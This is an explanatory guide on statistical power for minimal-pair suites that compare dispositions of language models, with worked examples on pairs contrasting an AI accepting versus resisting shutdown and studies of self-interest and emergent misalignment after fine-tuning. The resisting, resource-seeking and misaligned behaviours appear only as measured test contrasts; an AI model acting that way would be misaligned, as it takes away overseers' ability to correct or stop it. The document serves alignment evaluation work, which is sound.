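# How many minimal pairs are needed to compare the dispositions of language models

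## Minimal pairs, preference scores and statistical power

A minimal-pair disposition suite measures a disposition of a language model, meaning a stable tendency towards one kind of behaviour. Each item is a pair of texts that differ only in the trait under test. For example, an AI system accepts shutdown in one text and resists it in the other. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word of a text, so the tester can compute the probability of each text and record which is more probable. The measure of the disposition comes from these records across the whole suite.

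Researchers use such suites to compare two models, or two checkpoints of the same model (copies saved at different points in its training). The method suits base models, which have finished pretraining on large collections of text but have not been trained as assistants, because scoring does not require a model to follow instructions or write an answer. Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to any disposition, so researchers need enough pairs to tell a real difference from chance. Evaluators disagree about how many that is.

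Minimal pairs come from linguistics. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) describes the original form, a grammatical sentence paired with an ungrammatical one that differs in a single feature, as in BLiMP, an English collection on which many later suites are modeled. Tests of dispositions keep this design but contrast responses that reflect different dispositions. *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026) uses 50 prompts about the treatment of animals, each with one ending that sides with animal welfare and one that acknowledges the concern but concludes otherwise, and scores them on two base models. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) has a small open model choose between STOP, which accepts a shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. *Alignment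 Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives base models 4,174 two-choice scenarios, some of them about avoiding shutdown. The last two tests use a closely related format, in which the prompt includes both options and the test records which label the model picks.

### From two log-probabilities to a margin

Here is an invented pair about shutdown:

- The engineer said she would switch the AI system off at noon. At noon the system accepted the shutdown.
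- The engineer said she would switch the AI system off at noon. At noon the system resisted the shutdown.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability in the light of the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, a number so small that testers work with its logarithm instead and add where they would have multiplied. Log-probabilities are negative, and the one closer to zero belongs to the more probable text. Suppose two checkpoints, A and B, produce these values:

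| Checkpoint | Accepting text | Resisting text | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −31.4 | −30.9 | −0.5 |
| B | −30.2 | −31.1 | +0.9 |

The margin is the log-probability of the text that the suite's author counts as aligned, minus that of the other text. A positive margin means that the model gives the aligned text a higher probability. With natural logarithms, a margin of 0.9 makes the aligned text about two and a half times as probable as the other. The preference rate is the share of pairs in the suite with a positive margin. The paired difference is B's score minus A's score on the same pair. In this example, the difference in margins is 1.4, and the difference in yes-or-no scores is 1 because only B's margin is positive. A pair on which only one of the two models has a positive margin is called a discordant pair.

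Subtracting one text's log-probability from the other's removes most of the effect of what they share, such as a rare name or an odd phrase, which would otherwise obscure the difference between them. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair, and a weaker one where the sentences differ more in meaning. Subtraction therefore helps less when pairs are loosely matched. Length also matters, because each extra token lowers the total log-probability. Brazilek and Dunn average the log-probability over the tokens of each ending, while *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) matches the two endings in length.

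The average margin can distinguish models that have the same preference rate. On the animal-welfare items, both base models favoured the aligned ending 48 times out of 50, so the rate could hardly rise, but their average margins were 0.77 and 0.59. Brazilek and Dunn used the margin as their main measure for that reason. However, a margin may also grow simply because a model has become more confident about text in general.

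Neither score measures what a model would do. Davaripour warns that a preference for KEEP does not demonstrate a motive or a wish to survive. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tracks how fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) shifts the per-token margin on each item. It states that this shift does not directly estimate how often the model writes misaligned answers, and it measures those answers separately.

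### Two checkpoints and 200 pairs

The following data are invented too, and serve as the running example from here on. Checkpoints A and B score the same 200 pairs.

| | B favours aligned text | B favours its opposite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favours aligned text | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| A favours its opposite | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

A's preference rate is 60 percent and B's is 66 percent, a gap of 6 percentage points. Does B really differ from A?

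Only the discordant pairs, those on which the checkpoints disagree, can show which checkpoint is ahead, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains for a test of question answering. Here the checkpoints agree on 148 pairs, and the other 52 split 32 to 20 in B's favour. A fair coin tossed 52 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. McNemar's test is based on this idea, and Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, recommends it for yes-or-no scores on shared items.

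The same data also give a range for the size of the gap. The paired difference is +1 on 32 pairs, −1 on 20 and 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.06, or 6 points. The standard error is the typical distance between this average and the true value, if the 200 pairs are a random draw from a larger supply. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) computes it by dividing the standard deviation of the paired differences by the square root of the number of pairs. Here that is 0.506 divided by 14.1, which is 0.036, or 3.6 points.

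Treating the two rates as if they came from separate sets of pairs would have given 4.8 points. Pairing helps because A and B tend to favour the aligned text on the same pairs. If a sample happens to contain many pairs whose aligned text is the more natural sentence, both rates rise, and subtracting one from the other cancels the rise.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. In the example it runs from about −1 to +13 points. If a tester repeatedly drew new suites and computed an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true gap. The interval in the example contains zero, so the data are compatible with no difference, and equally compatible with a gap of 12 points, twice what the tester observed.

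The significance level is the rate of false alarms that the tester accepts. At a two-sided level of 5 percent, one in twenty comparisons between models with no true difference will be significant, in one direction or the other. To be significant at this level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is about 7 points in the example, so a 6-point gap is not significant.

A test can also miss a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If the true gap between A and B were 6 points, a test on a suite like this one would detect it only about 39 percent of the time. A non-significant result here is therefore weak evidence that the checkpoints are alike.

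The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the design would detect with a stated power, by convention 80 percent. It equals 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are needed to reach significance and 0.84 to raise the power to 80 percent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the same multiple for chat models. In the running example, the minimum detectable effect is 10 points. This is a planning figure, though readers often mistake it for a threshold that an observed gap has to pass. In this suite, an observed gap of 8 points would be significant, and a true gap of 7 points would reach significance in about half of all attempts. Formulas for the number of pairs needed to detect a target effect use the same quantities.

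### What can make the score vary

The interval above accounts only for error from the choice of pairs, and an evaluator has at least two other sources of error to consider. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values built on 225 short scenarios, follows a scheme by Biderman and colleagues that separates variation due to items, repeated runs of the evaluation, and prompts or scoring methods. It also specifies which of these each interval covers, which is a practice worth copying. The list needs some adjustment for a minimal-pair suite.

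The first source of variation is the author's choice of pairs. Another author with the same brief would have written different pairs and got a different score. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always repeats its own answer to a given question, the number right has a standard deviation of 5 from the draw of questions alone, so a lead of two means little. The problem is worst in small suites. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow task) typically use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, which leaves their misalignment rates sensitive to the particular questions.

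Wording and prompt format are another source of variation. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), which tests how far an assertively framed claim sways a model's answer, the same effect measured 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 points under three families of prompt. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) ran two personality questionnaires on 13 small open models. In most of these models, rewording the task instruction or changing the option symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the question did. Both tests use explicit questions. A pair of plain texts has no option symbols and often no instruction, which should remove some of this variation, but the choice of words can still affect the result.

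Scores can also vary between training runs. Two runs on the same data can produce models that score differently if they use different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs that differed only in seed. Their scores on its ability test differed by more than the effect of any change in data or training recipe it studied. Adding more pairs would not have revealed this variation, because pairs measure only the model being tested. Run variance doesn't matter when the question is whether two particular model files, A and B, differ, but it matters a great deal when someone claims that a training method caused the difference.

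Published error bars often cover only some of the sources of variation. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about misaligned AI to the pretraining data raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent on one set of questions, a gap as large as the one in the running example. Their error bars show the spread across eight prompt formats but not the variation from the choice of questions or from repeated pretraining runs, which were too expensive to do. Brazilek and Dunn measured variation between training runs instead. They fine-tuned on texts with and without a given feature, using five seeds for each, and judged the average gap between the two versions by how much it varied from seed to seed on a fixed set of 50 items. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian suite of grammatical pairs, accounts for both items and training runs in its intervals by resampling the pairs and the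 five training runs behind each score. It compares two conditions on the same resampled pairs.

Likelihood scoring avoids the randomness of sampled answers. A chatbot asked the same question twice may answer differently, and in Kaplan's comparisons of chat models this randomness made up between 73 and 96 percent of the variability. In likelihood scoring, the tester reads the probabilities directly, and the same checkpoint gives the same texts the same log-probabilities every time, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Miller works through a case in which this removes two thirds of the variance that comes with grading a single sampled answer. Some of this gain can be lost, though. Miller also shows that forcing a model to give its single likeliest answer may increase the variance between questions, and a preference rate involves much the same rounding, since it counts a margin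 of 0.01 the same as a margin of 5.

### Two answers to how many

Some evaluators would answer the question about A and B by writing more pairs, and Miller advises at least 1,000 independent questions for a new test. On this view, the suite is a sample from a much larger population of possible pairs, and only a larger sample reduces the sampling error.

The alternative is to use far fewer pairs and measure each one precisely, using several wordings and scoring margins instead of yes or no. Among tests of chat models, Kaplan's instrument comes closest to this approach. It has 30 questions in six wordings each, and could detect drifts of about 3 points in a model near the top of the scale and roughly 6 to 11 points in noisier models.

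The number of minimal pairs needed depends first on whether the pairs are a sample. If they are all the tester cares about, the difference between the models' scores on them is a fixed quantity and, as Kotawala notes, no hypothesis test is needed. If they are a sample, the number depends on how much the paired difference varies from pair to pair, whether pairs built from one template count as separate evidence, and whether a few pairs determine the score. It also depends on how much training runs vary and how large the real differences between models are, neither of which can be learned from a test suite alone.

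## The case for a thousand or more independent pairs

Evaluators who favour large suites do so because the differences they hope to find are often small. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected claims of a new best result on nine language tests, and the average gain per test ranged from 0.4 to 3.9 points. Those tests measure ability, and dispositions may change in larger or smaller steps. But a slow drift during training would appear as small gaps between neighbouring checkpoints. If a disposition shifted by one point between each checkpoint and the next, a suite that detects only ten-point gaps would not reveal the drift until ten such shifts had accumulated.

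Small suites also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. Suppose the true gap between checkpoints A and B in the running example is 6 points. With 200 pairs, the result is significant only when chance pushes the observed gap above 7 points, and these significant gaps average about 9.5 points. Readers who see only the significant results would overestimate the change by more than half. With more pairs, the threshold falls below the true gap and most of the exaggeration disappears.

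### From a target difference to a number of pairs

Call the true difference between two models *d* and the item variance *s*², which is the variance of the paired difference from pair to pair. With *n* independent pairs, the standard error of the average difference is *s*/√*n*, and an observed difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 of these. If the tester drew new suites over and over, the observed differences would form a bell curve centred on *d*. Eighty percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, so the test has 80 percent power when the significance threshold falls at that point:

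*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/√*n*

This is the minimum detectable effect of a suite with *n* pairs. Solving for *n* gives the number of pairs needed to detect a chosen difference:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*², or about 7.85 × item variance / difference²

Miller derives the same formula with extra terms for the randomness of sampled answers. Those terms are zero in likelihood scoring. The formula also works for margins if *s* and *d* are both in units of log-probability.

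Because the difference is squared, halving it quadruples the number of pairs. Doubling the item variance only doubles the number.

Miller applies the formula to a test with scores anywhere between 0 and 1. With an item variance of 1/9 and a target difference of 3 points, it gives 969 questions, which is the basis for the advice to use at least 1,000. Miller says the inputs are fictional, but the item variance is also miscalculated. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12 for each model. With the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes, the difference between two such scores also has a variance of 1/12, which lowers the count to 727. (A correlation of one third would give 1/9.) The error hardly matters for a rule of thumb, but the figure of 1,000 depends on its assumptions. It suits a tester who wants to detect a difference of 3 points when the item variance is about 0.1.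 The yes-or-no scores in the running example have more than twice that variance.

Before doing the calculation, the tester has to choose a target difference that is large enough to matter. Two systems almost never score exactly alike, so a large enough test will make even a trivial difference statistically significant, as *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) points out. A suite of 20,000 pairs is useful only to someone who would act on a gap of one point.

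### Yes-or-no scores

When each pair is scored yes or no, the item variance is the discordant share minus *d*². A variance is the average square minus the square of the average. The squared paired difference is 1 on a discordant pair and 0 on every other pair, so its average is the discordant share.

In the running example, 26 percent of pairs are discordant and the gap is 6 points, so the item variance is 0.26 − 0.0036, or 0.2564. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.2564 / 0.0036, about 559 pairs. The suite has 200, a little over a third of that.

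Other sample-size formulas for McNemar's test give slightly different answers, mainly because they assume a different variance when a real difference exists, as *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* explains. Connor's 1987 formula is a common choice, and Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided* provides code for it. Connor's formula subtracts *d*² from the discordant share only in the term with 0.84. The term with 1.96 uses the square root of the discordant share alone, because *d* is zero if the models do not differ. For the running example, it gives 565 pairs instead of 559. The two formulas differ more when the gap is large. In Zarathu's example, one outcome occurs on 45 percent of pairs and its opposite on 5 percent, and Connor's formula gives 23 pairs where the simpler one gives 17.

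The table shows how many pairs the simpler formula gives for various differences. The first column of counts uses the discordant share from the running example.

| True difference | 26% of pairs discordant | 12% discordant | 6% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20,400 | 9,400 | 4,700 |
| 2 points | 5,100 | 2,350 | 1,170 |
| 3 points | 2,260 | 1,040 | 520 |
| 5 points | 810 | 370 | 180 |
| 10 points | 200 | 90 | impossible |

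The last entry is impossible because the gap between two preference rates cannot exceed the share of pairs on which the models disagree. The 90 pairs in the entry beside it would include only about 11 on which the models disagree, too few for the normal distribution to be a good approximation.

A suite can be smaller when fewer of its pairs are discordant, and similar models produce fewer discordant pairs. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy that takes up less memory. In the median comparison, one version was right and the other wrong on 12 percent of questions, and the middle half of the comparisons ranged from about 6 to 23 percent. Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run may be similarly close, but these figures come from ability tests, so a tester would have to measure the share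 of discordant pairs on a disposition suite.

The discordant share also depends on the test. On MMLU, a broad exam, Singh found a typical discordant share of 14 percent, against about 5 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA is harder but needs only about a third as many items for the same precision, because the number needed depends on how often the two models differ. A suite of pairs that every model finds easy can have as few discordant pairs as one that every model finds hard.

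So no suite has a single minimum detectable effect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* therefore reports one for each comparison, along with the number of discordant items. *PolyRoute* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026), which tests how well systems sort customer messages in twelve languages, reports that 322 messages are too few to detect differences below about 4 points among the best systems. By the formula above, that limit corresponds to systems that disagree on about 7 percent of messages. On a set of 156 messages that mix languages, two other systems scored 85 and 79 percent, and the difference was not significant.

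The base-model suite of Tice and colleagues is large enough to detect the differences that matter on this view. It has 2,671 questions drawn from articles and 1,503 drawn from textbooks. If 26 percent of them were discordant, the minimum detectable effects would be about 2.8 points for the article questions and 3.7 points for the textbook questions. Misaligned choices on the article questions rose 6 points after training on documents about misaligned AI, well above the 2.8-point minimum. On the textbook questions, the models trained with and without those documents both chose the misaligned action 40 percent of the time. This is good evidence against a 6-point shift on such questions, but the test could easily have missed a 2-point shift.

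### What pairing saves

A tester who ignored the pairing would add the variances of the two models' separate scores. In the running example, these are 0.6 × 0.4 for A and 0.66 × 0.34 for B, for a total of 0.464. The formula then gives 1,013 pairs instead of 559. The paired analysis needs 45 percent fewer pairs and no extra data, as long as the tester records both models' scores on each pair.

The saving from pairing grows with the correlation between the two models' scores. If the models have similar preference rates, a paired analysis needs roughly (1 − correlation) times as many pairs as an unpaired one. The correlation in the running example is 0.45, so a paired analysis needs about 55% as many pairs. Kotawala checked this rule on 40 comparisons among five open models on four ability tests. At the median, the unpaired analysis needed 2.15 times as many items as the paired one, and the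 ratio ranged from 1.3 to 5.4. For Singh's compressed models, which are more alike, the ratio was 4.2 across all comparisons and reached 14.7 on one test.

Wang offers testers who have no data yet a rule that holds on many ability tests, which is that the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of a single model's score. An unpaired analysis adds two such variances, so pairing halves the number of items needed. For A and B, the rule predicts a variance of 0.24, close to the actual 0.256. However, Wang's figures include the randomness of sampled answers, and it is unknown whether the rule holds for dispositions.

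The power calculator in *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, uses by default a formula for two separate proportions, which would give roughly the 1,013 pairs of the unpaired analysis. To get the smaller number that pairing allows, users have to choose the calculator's simulation option and enter the share of items on which the two models' results are linked.

### A shortcut that halves the number

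A more dangerous error makes suites too small. Many power calculators handle only separate groups, so a tester with paired data may multiply the calculator's result by (1 − correlation). Kotawala shows that this shortcut can give about half the number of pairs needed.

In Kotawala's example, two models score 65 and 60 percent with a correlation of 0.30, and the correct number of items is 1,028. Kotawala reports that a standard textbook formula and two widely used programs, G\*Power and the R package pwr, return 736 for these rates. Multiplying by 0.70 (1 − correlation) gives 515. Both figures are too low because they include only one model's variance, whereas the variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of both variances, less an allowance for the correlation. Multiplying by 0.70 makes that allowance correctly but doesn't restore the other model's variance.

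For the running example, the shortcut gives about 280 pairs, and a test with that many would have a power of about 50 percent instead of 80. The error is proportionally the same for all close comparisons, but it matters most when the gap is small, because a large gap is detectable even with half the proper number of pairs.

Testers can check a calculator by entering 65 and 60 percent. For two separate groups, it should give about 1,471 items per group. If it gives 736, the tester should double it. Multiplying 1,471 by 0.70 gives 1,030, which is almost exactly right. Computing the variance of the paired difference directly from the data is safer.

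### Showing that two checkpoints are alike

Safety testers often want to show that a disposition has not changed, for instance after further training. A non-significant difference does not show this, so they need an equivalence test. The tester sets a tolerance in advance, say 2 points either way, and concludes that the models are equivalent only if a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within it.

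Showing that two models differ by less than a set tolerance takes even more pairs. At the median discordant share of 12 percent, Singh calculates that a tester needs 1,855 items for a tolerance of 2 points, assuming that the true difference is zero. Singh's formula replaces the constant 1.96 with 1.645 and keeps 0.84. But 0.84 is too small for the stated power of 80 percent, because the interval can extend beyond the tolerance on either side. With 1,855 items, a tester comparing two equal models would succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent requires a constant of 1.28 instead of 0.84, and about 2,570 items.

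If 26 percent of pairs are discordant, as in the running example, about 5,570 pairs are needed, and more if the true difference is not exactly zero. This is perhaps the best argument for very large suites, since a claim that nothing has changed can be as useful to a developer as the discovery of a change.

### Many dispositions at once

The counts so far are for one comparison on one disposition, but some studies measure more than one. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict from training data how fine-tuning will change a model, uses 200 questions for each of several failure modes, including deception and power-seeking. Each additional disposition adds another chance of a false alarm. If a tester compares two identical models on 20 dispositions, with independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64 percent.

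The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 dispositions, 5 percent becomes 0.25 percent, and the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.02. The required number of pairs grows by a factor of (3.02 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 1.9. Detecting a 6-point gap between A and B would take about 1,060 pairs for each disposition instead of 559, or about 21,000 pairs across the suite.

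The factor grows slowly with the number of tests. Kotawala calculates 2.11 for 40 comparisons and 2.14 for 45. Other corrections are milder than Bonferroni's. Holm's method applies the strictest threshold to the strongest result and gradually relaxes it for the rest, so it never requires more pairs than Bonferroni's. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, which may suit an exploratory search across many dispositions. Testers have to count every comparison they made, including unreported ones, whichever method they use.

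A tester who keeps adding pairs and stops as soon as the gap becomes significant will also have more false alarms than the stated 5 percent. Some statistical tests remain valid whenever the tester stops, but they require a stricter threshold. Kotawala found that the stricter threshold multiplied the required sample size by 2.15 on a benchmark of 12,032 questions.

### Power by simulation

Formulas rely on the bell curve and fit only the tests for which someone has worked them out. Card and colleagues recommend simulation as a general method. For the running example it works like this:

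1. Choose the test and significance level for the real analysis, for instance McNemar's test at 5 percent.
2. Describe how chance produces the result on one pair. Only B favours the aligned text with probability 0.16, only A does with probability 0.10, and the two agree with probability 0.74.
3. Draw 200 results at random from these probabilities. This is one simulated suite.
4. Run the test on it, and note whether the result is significant and in B's favour.
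5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times. The share of suites with such a result is the power.
6. Try other numbers of pairs until the power reaches 80 percent.

The estimated power should be close to the formula's 39 percent for 200 pairs and 80 percent for 559 pairs. Step 2 does not use the preference rates themselves, because only the discordant pairs affect McNemar's test.

Card and colleagues work through a case in which a new model gains 2 points and the two models agree on 90 percent of items. With 500 items, the power is only about 25 percent, and a significant result exaggerates the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80 percent and the factor falls to 1.1. The formula gives 1,954 items for this case, which agrees well with their result. Five hundred items would be enough if the gain were 4 points, or if the models agreed on 97.5 percent of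 items.

Step 1 matters because versions of McNemar's test differ in power. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that two versions have considerably less power than the ordinary one: the exact conditional version, which uses the probabilities of fair coin tosses instead of a bell curve, and the ordinary version with a continuity correction. In Kotawala's simulations, which aimed for 80 percent power, the median power was 79 percent for the ordinary test and 76 percent for the exact conditional test.

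The tester can also choose a one-sided test, which checks for a change in only one direction. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses one because it tests only whether optimization has damaged a model. A one-sided test lowers the critical value from 1.96 to 1.645 and the number of pairs needed from 559 to 440. For dispositions, it is reasonable if the tester only wants to know whether a later checkpoint has become less aligned. The tester has to choose it before seeing the scores and can't use it to claim an improvement.

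Simulation is most useful where the simple formula fails, for example when there are very few discordant pairs or when margins are mostly small but occasionally very large. The tester replaces step 2 with a more realistic process or draws pairs at random from an earlier suite. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) provides a software library for such simulations. Kotawala used the second approach to check the formula. For three real comparisons with gaps between 6 and 10 points, random draws of the recommended size gave a significant result 80 to 83 percent of the time, close to the intended 80 percent.

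### What the calculation assumes

The formula behind all of these counts assumes that the pairs are drawn independently from a larger population of possible pairs. Five hundred pairs made by changing the names in 50 scenarios may carry much less information than 500 pairs from separate scenarios, and a generator that produces thousands of pairs with little effort may well produce them by making such small changes.

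It also assumes that the tester knows the item variance before building the suite. In practice, the tester estimates it from a pilot study or from earlier models. If the 200 pairs of the running example were the pilot, the discordant share of 26 percent would have a margin of error of 6 points, and the number of pairs needed for a 6-point gap could be from about 430 to 690. The next pair of checkpoints might also be more or less alike than the pilot pair. When Kotawala raised or lowered the assumed correlation by 0.10, the number of comparisons that fell short of the required size ranged from 9 to 12 out of 40, compared with 11 originally. Most comparisons gave the same result, and those that changed were already close to the required size.

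Finally, the calculation treats the two models as fixed, so it leaves out variation between training runs. *Alignment Forecasting* notes that some models drift on its questions after any fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to alignment. It therefore counts a shift only if the shift exceeds what harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. With 5,000 pairs, a tester could measure the gap between A and B to within about 1.4 points and still not know whether a second pair of training runs would show it.

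## The case for fewer pairs, measured more precisely

Halving the item variance halves the number of pairs needed, and evaluators who prefer small suites argue that much of this variance is avoidable. A yes-or-no score discards most of the information in a margin, testing each item with a single wording adds variation specific to that wording, and many pairs in a large suite barely distinguish the models.

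A small suite is also easier to check. Kaplan, for example, reviewed every question against written criteria, including that no reasonable reviewer would dispute which answer is aligned. Few testers could review several thousand generated pairs as carefully, and adding pairs does not help if they measure the wrong thing.

### Margins instead of yes or no

Miller gives an example of the effect of rounding. Suppose a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies from question to question and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance of these probabilities is 1/12. If the tester rounds each probability to 0 or 1, half of the scores become 0 and half become 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. The tester then needs three times as many questions to measure the average score with the same precision.

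Rounding can also bias the result. In Miller's other example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. Rounding them moves the average from 2/3 to 3/4 and raises the variance about fivefold.

The threefold saving also applies to a comparison of two models. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5 and rounding doesn't change it, the paired difference has a variance of 1/12 with probabilities and 1/4 with yes-or-no scores. Rounding usually weakens the correlation, which makes the saving a little larger.

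A tester can convert a margin into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), which gives the aligned text's share of the two texts' combined probability. A margin of −0.5 becomes 0.38, and a margin of 0.9 becomes 0.71. Miller's example applies if these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which case half of the margins lie between −1.1 and +1.1. Long texts can produce much larger margins. A margin of 5 becomes 0.993, so if most margins are that large, the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and using them instead of yes-or-no scores gains very little.

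Averaging the margins themselves avoids this problem, though a few extreme margins can dominate the average. The number of pairs this saves depends on how the margins are distributed. Suppose both models' margins follow bell curves of equal width centred near zero, with one mean slightly higher than the other. Yes-or-no scoring then needs arccos(*r*)/(1 − *r*) times as many pairs as averaging, where *r* is the correlation between the two models' margins and the angle is in radians. The factor is 1.6 for uncorrelated models, 2.1 at a correlation of 0.5 and 4.5 at 0.9. Neighbouring checkpoints are likely to have highly correlated margins, so averaging should help most in comparisons between them.

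The preference rates and discordant share in the running example would imply a correlation of about 0.66. Detecting the same change with 80 percent power would then take about 210 pairs instead of 559, and the existing 200 pairs would give 78 percent power instead of 39 percent. Real margins may not follow bell curves, so a tester should compute the variance of the paired differences from actual scores before relying on a reduction this large.

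A finer scale adds precision only if the scores spread across it. Kaplan also had a language model grade replies from 1 to 7, but 97 percent of the replies from the model fine-tuned on correct advice received a 7, so the grades added little precision. Margins have no such ceiling, but they can grow merely because the model has become more confident about all text. To check for this, a tester can score some pairs unrelated to the disposition and see whether those margins have grown too.

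### Several wordings of each scenario

With a chat model, a tester can reduce noise by asking the same question several times. In Miller's example of evenly spread probabilities, grading two answers to each question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and grading six cuts it by five ninths. More repeats bring the reduction closer to, but never past, the two thirds that a tester gets by reading the probabilities directly.

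Repeating a minimal pair therefore gains nothing, but testers can reword it. The variance of the average difference between two models is then roughly

(scenario variance + wording variance / *k*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of scenarios and *k* the number of wordings of each. More wordings shrink only the wording variance.

Suppose that half of the variance in the paired margins in the running example comes from wording. Writing six wordings of each scenario would reduce the number of scenarios needed from about 210 to about 120, and even unlimited wordings would not reduce it below 105. But 120 scenarios with six wordings each would require more than 700 pairs of texts. With that many pairs about separate scenarios, the tester could detect a difference about half as large as the reworded set could. Rewording is therefore worthwhile mainly when good scenarios are scarce or hard to write,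 as they may be for an unusual disposition.

### A test with 30 questions

Kaplan's test shows what a small set of questions can achieve, although it uses chat models and sampled replies. Kaplan tested the open models Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. One set of 30 questions measures self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks resources or autonomy beyond what its task requires. Another 30 measure whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six paraphrases, which gives 180 prompts per disposition. A larger language model classifies the replies, and the score is the share it labels aligned. Kaplan computes confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, so paraphrases of the same question don't count as independent questions.

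Kaplan first ran a null test, in which every version of a model answered every prompt twice, so the true difference between the two sets of replies was zero. Across 40 such comparisons on self-interest, the measured difference averaged 0.6 points and, ignoring sign, was typically about 3 points. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in two comparisons, the number expected by chance. A base model scored by likelihood would pass this test automatically. Comparing one checkpoint's scores on two sets of wordings of the same scenarios would be a more useful check for minimal pairs.

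To test whether the questions detect real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions with answers, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan measured drift against a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour whatever the content. With reasoning switched off, Qwen's self-interest score fell by about 5 points when 25 percent of the answers were harmful, 15 points at 50 percent, 30 at 75 percent and 43 at 100 percent. This steady fall as the share of harmful answers rose is good evidence that the questions measure something the training changed.

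The smallest drift the test could detect depended on how often the model gave aligned answers. The table shows the results for self-interest, and its last column follows from the sample-size formula.

| Model | Aligned replies | Minimum detectable drift with 30 questions | Questions needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | about 95% | 2.5 to 3.2 points | fewer than 30 |
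| Qwen, reasoning off | about 85% | 6.5 to 8.0 points | 50 to 77 |
| Llama | about 63% | 8.3 to 10.8 points | 83 to 140 |

Kaplan also used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, without paraphrasing them. The minimum detectable drift was between 11 and 23 points. For Llama it was about 20 points, roughly twice the figure for self-interest, and matching that figure would take about four times as many requests. This suggests that paraphrases are valuable, but the comparison is confounded. The two sets measure different dispositions, and using replies to six paraphrases also averages out the randomness of sampling, which does not affect minimal pairs.

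Choosing the setting with the lowest minimum detectable drift can also mislead a tester, because a change may hardly show in that setting. Qwen's scores varied least with reasoning on, when nearly all of its replies were aligned. The copy trained on 75 percent harmful answers then scored only 1 point below the copy trained on correct ones, compared with 30 points below with reasoning off. Kaplan attributes only part of this difference to the ceiling on the scale.

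When a comparison shows no clear drift, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90 percent confidence interval. For the Qwen copy trained on 75 percent harmful answers, with reasoning on, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound is 2.9 points. For Llama fine-tuned on correct advice, compared with the original model, the interval ran from −8.6 to +4.2, so the bound is 8.6 points. Neither difference was significant, but only the Qwen result rules out a drift of 5 points. With reasoning off and 25 percent harmful answers, Qwen's bound was 9.2 points, so the lack of a significant result there is little evidence against drift. Readers can compare these bounds with the tolerance they need, but Kaplan computed them after the experiments, so they are weaker evidence than an equivalence test with a tolerance fixed beforehand.

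Thirty questions per disposition can still add up to a large suite, because an average over many dispositions may hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan compared fine-tuned copies of Qwen on 47 questions covering seven traits. After training on harmful advice, the average over all seven showed no clear change, falling by 2.6 points with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Yet self-interest had fallen by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the latter result was borderline. If the traits had equal weight and the other five had not moved, the average would have fallen by about 5 points. Even a fall of that size would probably have gone undetected, because the width of the interval implies a minimum detectable drift of about 7.6 points.

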